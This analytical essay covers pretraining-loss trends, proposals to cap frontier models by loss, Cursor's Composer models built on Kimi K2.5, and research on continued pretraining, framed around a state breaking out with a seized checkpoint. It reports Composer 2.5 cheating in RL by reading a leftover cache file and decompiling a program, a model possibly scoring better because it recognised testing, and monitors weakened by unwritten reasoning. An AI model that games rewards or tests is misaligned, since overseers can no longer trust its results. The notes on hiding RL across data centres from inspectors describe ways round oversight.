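The pattern at OpenAI changed in early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 onwards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would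 have needed six and a half years to get from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. According to Techkoll, METR also sees a faster fall for Anthropic in 2026, but it is less distinct than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

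The drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss makes GPT-4o's checkpoint look much less valuable. Its owner could perhaps have matched o3 in the spring of 2025, but by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, 27 points above o3, and had a far better base model. How quickly today's checkpoints will lose value depends on why the loss fell. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research and computing power all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, in similar terms. If gw is right, part of the drop came from a backlog that OpenAI could use only once, and checkpoints should lose value more slowly from here. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects otherwise. According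 to Lorica, he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

METR's result is puzzling. If base models suddenly began improving seven times faster, capability scores should also have risen faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break at that point. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise scores while the loss stays flat, and OpenAI's models have combined it with base-model quality in different proportions over time.

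A comment by another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, fits this account. The slope of OpenAI's capability trend doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. On this reading, OpenAI's progress came mainly from RL in 2024 and 2025 and has relied more on pretraining since, with no obvious change in the overall pace. This seems plausible, but it is based on few models, and METR presents its note as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

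The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the drop might also be partly an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI tests its models on code and developers now train with more emphasis on code. OpenAI concedes that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the drop is an artefact, but mentions that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and that its figures may not correct for this. That would distort the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but should not affect comparisons among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which share the new tokenizer.

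### How fast an old checkpoint falls behind

Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, allow a better test because outsiders can measure every base model in the same way. In November 2026 Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model on web text, code and other material, all of it newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit the equation

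ECI score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly rise in scores among models with equally good bases, was 6.9 points, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on code instead of other text, which makes Ord's worry about code less pressing, at least for these models.

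As a rough estimate, a checkpoint whose owner always applied the latest post-training would gain about 6.9 points a year, while the open-weight frontier gained 13.3. It would fall behind by 6.4 points each year, or about six months of frontier progress.

Ivanov compared different base models of equal quality and did not retrain an old one. Newer bases may be better in ways that the loss does not capture, such as handling long documents, in which case 6.9 points a year would overstate the gain from further training an old checkpoint. DeepSeek's models provide a partial check because they are known to share an original base model. Epoch AI gives R1 139.3 points in January 2025 and V3.2 144.6 in December, a rise of about 6.1 points a year. That is close to Ivanov's figure, but his sample probably included both models, the uncertainty ranges are wide, and V3.2 also had continued pretraining.

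These rates come from developers who were free to train new base models. A state limited to one checkpoint would presumably put more of its compute into RL and might gain more from it. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially under a rule that left post-training as the main way to improve.

### Should governments or companies limit loss?

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support such a rule. The idea is part of a debate about "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier model development so that safety work can keep up. Developers would agree on limits based on the loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki gives the example of developing a successor to the current method of monitoring a model through its written reasoning.

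The argument for using loss is that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, so developers can treat a low loss as a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Loss also doesn't saturate, as ordinary tests do when models begin to answer everything correctly, and developers can measure it before they start RL. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI would get from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 to 0.70 in under five months at METR's estimate of the recent rate of decline, but would take almost three years at the rate before 2026.

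Loss is also useful to anyone worried about breakout because an inspector with access to a checkpoint could measure its loss directly, whereas the compute used to train it has to be reconstructed from records. Kaplan also considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute, noting that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

Kaplan nonetheless opposes basing a limit on loss. One objection is that, by the figures in the table above, a limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points. More generally, Ivanov's result suggests that holding loss constant would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov adds that this might still be worthwhile, and could even be the right amount of slowing.

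Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how they lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, or train partly on a different objective, and still end up with an equally good model after RL. Nothing discourages this, because customers do not pay for a low loss. By contrast, to make a finished model do worse on capability tests, developers would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate manipulation would be easy, but thinks most other measures would be even easier to game.

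Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would be more dangerous because it would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier RL. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. A badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to pursue reward instead of doing what its developers want, and more RL makes this worse. As evidence for the benefit of stronger base models, Kaplan reports that they behaved better in automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. The misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is suggestive at most, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

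Better base models can also be harder to monitor, a danger Kaplan acknowledges. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan responds that the models used as monitors will improve too. That may be true, but Kaplan is assuming that they will improve at least as quickly as the models they monitor.

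Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores taken after RL, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test the strongest models before release. This approach would catch a gain like the one from GPT-4o to o3, but only after the RL had been done. A state planning a breakout could keep a checkpoint that complied with every limit and postpone the RL until it was ready to break out.

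Time would help such a state. Zach Stein-Perlman, who prefers limits on compute, warned in reply to Davidmanheim that research on algorithms would continue under a limit on the models themselves. Post-training methods would improve while base models stayed the same, and each improvement would let a state get more capability from a checkpoint it already had.

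## Cursor's Composer: continuing another company's model

Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were developing their own models further, a state that takes over a checkpoint would be working on someone else's model. The best-documented example of this is Composer, a series of coding models from the San Francisco company Cursor. Cursor sells software that lets developers hand programming jobs to an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools. In March 2026, before it had pretrained any large model of its own, Cursor released Composer 2, which it had built from Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Composer 2 came close to the best American models on some coding tests.

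The launch post did not mention Kimi. Users found out almost at once, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor had an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Neither company mentions any help from Moonshot's engineers with the training.

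### Choosing a checkpoint

Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them on each token, is itself a continued model. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company pretrained an earlier model, K2, on 15 trillion tokens of text and then trained it on about 15 trillion more of text and images. Moonshot released only the finished model, after RL, so Cursor probably resumed pretraining on a model that had already been post-trained. If so, a state with only a finished commercial model could do the same.

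Cursor considered two other open models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how the company compared them with Kimi. One test used factual questions about programming, taken from moments when an earlier Composer had needed to look something up. Kimi answered 83.2% correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek 68.9%. DeepSeek did best at reproducing a file after a long series of edits and at predicting Cursor's private code, where its total loss was 15% below Kimi's. Sanger had written on social media that Kimi was the strongest on tests based on perplexity, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's lower loss. The report attributes the choice of Kimi to its generally strong performance and its efficiency on Cursor's systems.

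Cursor ignored how well the candidate models scored as coding agents, because RL changes those scores too much for them to be a useful guide. Kimi scored 36.0% on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, which was lower than the first Composer. An inspector who had tested Kimi as a coding agent would have had little warning of what Cursor could make from it.

### Continued pretraining

Cursor spent most of the compute for this stage on passages of 32,000 tokens, mainly code. It then trained for a shorter time on passages of up to 256,000 tokens and finished with brief fine-tuning on selected coding tasks. Moonshot had trained K2 with an optimizer called MuonClip, while Cursor used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so it evidently did not use Moonshot's optimizer state. Each doubling of the training reduced the loss on Cursor's code by roughly the same amount, so returns diminished.

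The team tested the value of continued pretraining on a smaller model, Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. They gave copies a small, medium or large amount of it, then put every copy through the same fine-tuning and RL run. Copies with a lower loss before RL earned a higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

Three amounts of continued pretraining on one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, and the weakest copy might also have caught up with more RL. But this was a controlled experiment where only the continued pretraining differed, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's published losses compare models that differ in many ways. It suggests that a state that went straight to RL would gain less from each RL step. Avoiding this would take time and a large collection of text in the field the state cares about.

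### Reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions

In the RL stage, the model worked on programming problems inside copies of Cursor's product. Each attempt ran in a separate virtual machine, where the model could edit files, run commands and search the web. Cursor's platform can run hundreds of thousands of these machines. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well written.

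In one CursorBench task, for example, a developer complains that a program reported failure after three attempts, although the second and third had succeeded. The developer attaches a piece of code and the program's logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The model has to trace the fault to a bug in another tool, which had translated the code in a way that let an old error persist between attempts.

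Cursor's algorithm is close to GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, but it does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four attempts all solve a problem and earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, because the last one is slightly untidy. GRPO would give the untidy attempt an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed completely and earned 0. Without the division, the untidy attempt gets −0.0075 and a complete failure gets −0.75. On long tasks, Cursor also lets the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries too, so the model learns to keep the information it will need.

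During RL, the average score on held-out tasks rose, and so did the best-of-K score, which counts only the best of K attempts. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush suggests that the model was learning new solutions as well as favouring ones it already knew. The rise in best-of-K supports the ProRL side of the dispute over what RL adds, though only weakly if K was below the tens or hundreds of attempts at which Yue and colleagues' base models outscored the RL-trained versions.

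Cursor generated the model's attempts at tasks in data centres in the United States and Europe. After each training step, it sent those data centres only the changes to the weights, which compressed to a few gigabytes. The files went through ordinary cloud storage, so the data centres needed no direct link to the training cluster. A state could spread the same work over data centres that normally serve customers. Other governments would find this harder to detect or sabotage than a pretraining run on a single site.

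### How good the models were

The technical report gives these scores, in per cent. Where there are two figures, the second is the developer's own.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual (software repairs) | Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
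| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Composer 2 clearly improved on Composer 1.5, but its gain over Kimi depends on the test. The gain was 25 points on CursorBench and 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it was nearly nine points using Cursor's measurement of Kimi but less than one using Moonshot's. Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' work and trained Composer in the same software, so the larger gain there is unsurprising. Cursor argues that public tests are less realistic because their typical solution changes 7 to 10 lines of code, compared with 181 for CursorBench. That may be true, but a claim to have nearly reached the frontier needs support from a test Cursor didn't build.

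Cursor released Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi checkpoint, on 18 May. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports results from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Composer 2.5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, compared with 65 for GPT-5.5 and 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 at their high reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, while Opus cost $4.14.

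Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains how the company improved the checkpoint through further training. The model had begun to solve most of its training problems, and it learns little from a problem it solves on every attempt. Cursor therefore used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before and made them harder. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's tests check the result.

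Cursor also began to correct individual mistakes. An attempt may include hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that does not exist hardly affects the final reward. The training software now inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and records the model's new probabilities. It then trains the model to produce them without the reminder.

The harder tasks also led the model to cheat. Once, when asked to rebuild a deleted function, it found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the answer from it. Another time it decompiled a program to recover code it was supposed to write. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents. Both are examples of the danger Kaplan sees in heavy RL. A state in a hurry would have less time to look for such cheating.

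### How much compute Cursor added

The claim that a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from Kimi comes from one social-media post by Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, quoted in Techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026). Robinson was answering people who had just discovered the Kimi connection, so he had a reason to stress Cursor's own contribution. News reports such as VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* repeat the figure without adding independent evidence.

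The figure for Composer 2.5 has a weaker source. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share of the compute at 85%. Digital Applied (2026) attributes that number to DataCamp, which estimated it from Cursor's announcement. The announcement's text does not include the number, so DataCamp may have read it from the accompanying training chart.

With B for Kimi's compute and A for Cursor's, the two claims imply

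Composer 2: A / B = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

Composer 2.5: A / B = 0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7

Kimi's two pretraining runs and a long-document stage used about 30.7 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, Kimi's own compute is 6 × 32 billion × 30.7 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This excludes Moonshot's RL, for which no figure is available. If Robinson and DataCamp were counting in FLOP, the totals are roughly as follows.

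| Model | Inherited from Kimi | Added by Cursor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.9 × 10^24 (25%) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 (15%) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |

The amounts of compute added look high. Composer 2 came out about six weeks after Moonshot's report on K2.5. To add 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, Cursor would have needed about 5,000 Nvidia B300 chips running continuously at the speed Tao and colleagues measured in pretraining. That is possible, but it is a lot for a company that soon afterwards said it was short of compute.

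Robinson may have meant chip time rather than FLOP. RL does less arithmetic per chip-hour than pretraining, about a twentieth as much for R1-Zero. If Cursor's chips did a fifth as much arithmetic per hour as Moonshot's, Kimi's share of Composer 2's FLOP would be about 63% instead of 25%. The table's absolute figures are therefore best read as upper estimates.

Even in chip time, the quarter that Composer inherited is far below R1's 95%. The difference comes from how much training Cursor added, not from a base model that took less compute, since Kimi's pretraining used nearly twice as many FLOP as V3's. R1 had no continued pretraining, and its attempts at mathematics problems probably averaged a few thousand tokens, whereas Composer's attempts at software tasks can run to hundreds of thousands. Cursor had already increased its RL more than twentyfold for Composer 1.5, and Sanger mentions a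 further fourfold increase for Composer 2. DeepSeek was also the first to apply large-scale RL to V3, when a little of it brought large gains. Moonshot had already made those early gains with Kimi, so Cursor needed more compute to improve the model further.

Starting from an existing checkpoint saved Cursor proportionally much less than it saved DeepSeek. DeepSeek would have needed about 20 times as much chip time to make R1 without V3, while Cursor would have needed a third more compute for Composer 2 without Kimi and 18% more for Composer 2.5. At the pretraining speed, 10,000 B300 chips would take 24 days to perform the FLOP listed in the table for Cursor's part of Composer 2 and 32 days for the whole model, so a breakout estimate that ignored the checkpoint would be off by about a week.

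Starting from Kimi still saved Cursor from having to collect 30 trillion tokens, design a trillion-parameter model and learn to pretrain one without the run failing. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with Cursor's Federico Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, presents using an open base as a way to get a useful model to customers fast. Cursor's preparation began before the six weeks, though. It had already built two Composers, the simulated sessions and the software for training in them, and the technical report lists 54 contributors. A state that seized Kimi's weights but lacked a comparable team would have taken much longer.

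### A specialist, and its successor

Composer specializes in coding, which limits what a state can infer from its success. Cassano argues that a model's weights have a finite capacity, and that giving all of it to software engineering makes the model better and cheaper to run. Composer 2.5 accepts only text, although Kimi K2.5 can also interpret images. Software is also unusually well suited to RL because a program's tests can check the result. A coding specialist might be enough for a state that wanted to find security flaws or automate AI research. A state that wanted a model for biology or military planning would need different data, and rewards that are harder to automate.

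Cursor soon stopped relying on Kimi. Robinson had promised full pretraining in his March post, and when Cursor announced Composer 2.5 in May, it said that it and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. In June, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* gave a range of ten to twenty times. 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026) reported that the model had 1.5 trillion parameters and that training used more than 100,000 chips.

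This was almost certainly Grok 4.5, which came out on 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Musk describing it as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models, but faster and cheaper. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes joint training on a deliberately broader mixture than Composer's, including scientific papers, office work and trillions of tokens of Cursor's data. Cursor left CursorBench out of the published results, partly because the training data accidentally included an old copy of the company's code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on that test.

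Cursor gave several reasons for starting again. The partnership with SpaceX had ended its shortage of compute. According to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a talk by Robinson, fixing the remaining weaknesses in Composer's behaviour also required a bigger model trained on broader data. The Composer 2 report had already said that rival models of similar ability were probably larger. Cursor may also have wanted to end its dependence on a Chinese supplier, though it does not say so.

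Another possible reason is that reusing Kimi would have saved little compute. If Composer 2.5 used 6.7 times as much compute as Kimi's pretraining, a model with ten times Composer 2.5's total would use 67 times as much, and reusing Kimi would save only about 1.5% of the compute. At the B300 speed used above, 100,000 chips could repeat Kimi's pretraining in about 19 hours. Cursor would also have had to keep Kimi's size and most of its design. A state with a cluster that large would face the same choice. An old checkpoint would be most useful to a state that had only a few thousand chips or did not know how to pretrain.

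Cursor promised in July to keep releasing models of Composer's size, but by early November the models menu on its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed only Grok. SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company in August. The partners have since replaced the base model again. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base than Grok 4.6's, followed by a longer RL run on problems that take many hours. Grok 4.7 beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 71.0% to 70.0% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of command-line tasks lasting several hours, it scored 37.6% and Fable scored 57.9%.

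## Experiments on when continued pretraining matches a fresh start

DeepSeek and Cursor both eventually went back to training from random weights, but neither published a comparison with continuing from the old checkpoint. Researchers have made that comparison on much smaller models. When model size stays the same, continued training has come very close to matching a fresh start with half the compute or less. The results are less favourable when the new model is larger than the old one, or when the checkpoint has already been trained heavily for its size.

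### Why a finished model learns slowly

A setting called the learning rate controls how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. Developers start with a high rate so that the model learns quickly, then lower it so that the weights can settle. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, used a common schedule based on the cosine curve:

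learning rate = minimum + ½ × (peak − minimum) × (1 + cos(π × progress))

Progress runs from 0 to 1 after a brief warm-up. With a peak of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, the learning rate is 0.000165 halfway through the run and 0.00003 at the end. Someone who resumes training at the final rate takes steps a tenth of the size the original developer took at the peak, so the model adapts slowly to new text. Re-warming remedies this by raising the rate again and then lowering it over the new run. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), a preliminary version of the same work, studied re-warming on a model with 410 million parameters.

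Re-warming makes the model forget because large steps change weights it was using to predict the old text. If all the new text is in German, nothing in the training corrects the damage to its English. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and then on 200 billion tokens of German. The model's loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56, so the probability it typically gave to the right token fell from about 11% to 3%.

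Replay limits this by mixing some of the old data into the new. When a quarter of the 200 billion tokens came from the Pile, the model's loss on the Pile was only 2.33, and it still learned German almost as well. The researchers ran a similar test on a model with 10 billion parameters, using SlimPajama, a newer and cleaner English collection. They compared both results with a fresh model trained on all the old and new data.

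| Model | Training | Loss on old data | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million, German | From scratch, 500 billion tokens | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| | Continued, 200 billion, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | Continued, 200 billion, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 10 billion, English | From scratch, 600 billion tokens | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| | Continued, 300 billion, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
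| | Continued, 300 billion, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |

Continuing with replay therefore saved 60% of the compute in the German test and 50% in the English one. The continued models did better than the fresh ones on the new data and worse on the old, which the averages don't show. The gap of 0.02 at 10 billion parameters is also more meaningful than it looks, because the fresh model trained on both collections beat one trained on the Pile alone by only 0.03 on the Pile.

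A state with only the model file would have no original data to replay and would have to substitute similar text, which Ibrahim and colleagues did not test. A company's private files might include both the data and a checkpoint saved before the learning rate was lowered, which is a better starting point because it avoids the disruption caused by raising the rate again. DeepSeek continued from such a checkpoint of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, training it on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay.

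Researchers still disagree about how high the learning rate should go. Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, found that any re-warming made their Nvidia model worse, and that starting from the old minimum and going lower worked best. They were adding 300 billion tokens, mostly of familiar data, to a model that had already seen 8 trillion. Ibrahim and colleagues were doubling the training with a new collection, which probably explains the difference, because it leaves more to learn and more time to recover from the re-warming. Nobody has a reliable rule, and *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) notes that developers still choose such settings largely by trial and error. A state would need time for test runs, but it could tune the data mixture cheaply on a small model first, since *Replaying pre-training data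 improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the benefit of replay is fairly consistent across model sizes.

### Checkpoints that have already had a lot of training

Parmar and colleagues continued pretraining a 15-billion-parameter model that had averaged 48.9 on four tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. After another 100 billion tokens, equal to 1.25% of its original training, it averaged 55.0. It reached 56.1 after 300 billion and 56.8 after a trillion, so 100 billion tokens were enough for most of the gain.

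Most of the improvement depended on the choice of data. Continuing for 300 billion tokens on the original mixture raised the average only to 51.5. The improved recipe gave more weight to good sources and added 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers, which help a model use knowledge it already has. The team chose the recipe by its scores on the same four tests, which inflates the result. They did not train a model from scratch for comparison, so the experiment shows that a checkpoint can improve with little further training, but not that it can match a fresh start.

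More pretraining can also make a checkpoint harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version and about the same as the 1.5-trillion-token version.

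To find out why, they trained tiny models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise hurt it. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining. A lower learning rate reduces the damage, but it also limits what the model can learn.

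This may not be a problem for large models. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, though they left RL for later work. OLMo-1B showed the problem at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter models had at most about 430. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per parameter, or 400 per active parameter. Kimi K2.5 was trained on 30 per parameter, or 960 per active parameter. V3 is within the range that looked safe by either count, but Kimi is above it if only active parameters matter, and the experiments included no mixture-of-experts models.

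A related problem is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. It differs from forgetting, because a model can retain all its old knowledge and still learn slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. They also reset the optimizer for each language, so any decline had to come from the weights.

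All the models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The smallest slowed almost immediately. A model with 83 million parameters slowed only after seven cycles, or about 3,400 tokens per parameter, which is far more than V3 or Kimi has had. But the onset increased less than proportionally with model size, so that ratio can't be assumed to hold for a model 10,000 times larger.

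There is little evidence from released models. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated several models with newer material and measured the gain in F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 555 tokens per parameter gained 0.09, while others trained on 2,000 and 2,740 gained 0.07 and 0.05. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on about 1,870, was an exception to this downward trend and gained only 0.02. The less heavily trained models also tended to be larger, which alone could explain the trend.

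Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured the diminishing returns more systematically, with over 450 runs on models of 15 million to a billion parameters. They trained each model on D₁ tokens of web text, continued for D₂ tokens on code or mathematics, and found that the loss followed

loss = A × D₁^(−a) × D₂^(−b + c × ln D₁) + E

where A, E, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the results. More original training lowers the loss through the first power. It also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each doubling of the added tokens helps less. The effect on ordinary continued pretraining was modest. A simpler formula, in which D₁ and D₂ just add up, fitted much worse. That is partly to be expected, because a token of web text teaches a model less about code than a token of code does.

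### Making the model larger or smaller

A state that wants a bigger model than the one it took over can enlarge a checkpoint by copying parts of it and training the copies until they differ. Liew and Kato doubled the number of layers by stacking a second copy of all the layers on top of the original. They grew models from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters, starting from checkpoints trained on 9 billion or 74 billion tokens. Loss was 0.008 lower with the 74-billion-token checkpoint after 148 billion further tokens, but only 0.004 lower after 258 billion.

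The grown models began well ahead of a fresh model with a billion parameters, but the fresh model eventually overtook them. From such results, Liew and Kato estimate the number of training tokens at which the head start no longer helps. For a checkpoint with 100 billion parameters, this threshold is 13 trillion tokens. If the original developer trained the checkpoint on 13 trillion tokens, and the new owner doubled its size and trained it on 13 trillion more, a fresh model of the doubled size would do equally well with only 13 trillion in total. This estimate extrapolates a hundredfold beyond the largest model they trained.

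A better method of copying might raise the threshold. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, note that the average size of the weights rises from layer to layer in a well-trained model. Stacking puts the small weights of the first layers directly after the large weights of the last, and some of the training then goes to repairing this break. Copying each layer in place (1, 1, 2, 2 instead of 1, 2, 1, 2) avoids the break and gave better results. The researchers also doubled the number of experts in mixture-of-experts models and added a little random noise to the copies. Without noise, identical experts receive identical corrections and do not easily become different.

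Their largest test grew a mixture-of-experts model from 17 to 70 billion parameters, using a trillion tokens. The grown model was 10.6% more accurate on average than a fresh model that received the same amount of new compute. When the comparison included the compute already spent on the small model, growing the model worked about as well as starting fresh, or slightly better. A state that inherits a checkpoint has not paid for the earlier compute, so the 10.6% figure is the relevant one. But the training run was far shorter than those used for current frontier models.

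Converting a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token, into a mixture of experts is less promising. The usual method makes the experts by copying part of each layer several times, then adds an untrained router to choose among them. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that the longer the dense model had trained, the more slowly the converted one improved. They think this is because the copies already work so well that further training does little to make them specialise. When a dense model with a billion parameters was turned into eight experts, the threshold was only about 4 billion tokens. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to reset some of the copied weights to random values so that the experts start out different. The problem matters little to a state that takes over a model like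 V3 or Kimi, which already has experts and a trained router.

Shrinking a model makes it cheaper to run, and therefore to train with RL. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared small models trained from scratch with larger models that were cut to half their size and retrained on 50 billion tokens. When the models trained from scratch got 250 billion tokens, as many as the original training and the retraining combined, they generally matched or beat models that had lost whole structures such as layers. Models cut by removing individual weights kept more of the original's performance, though not on every test.

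### Knowledge, context length and vocabulary

Adding knowledge is the easiest change, as long as the new data is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues got poor results when they trained a model on one subject area after another, and they recommend blending them. Their results also suggest that training on mediocre data first does little harm. The 10-billion-parameter model that moved from the Pile to the cleaner SlimPajama reached a loss of 2.00 on SlimPajama, while a model trained only on SlimPajama for 300 billion tokens reached 2.05. But a low average loss does not show that a model has unlearned particular errors or biases, and the experiments did not test for that. Replaying the old data could even reinforce them unless the new owner cleaned it first.

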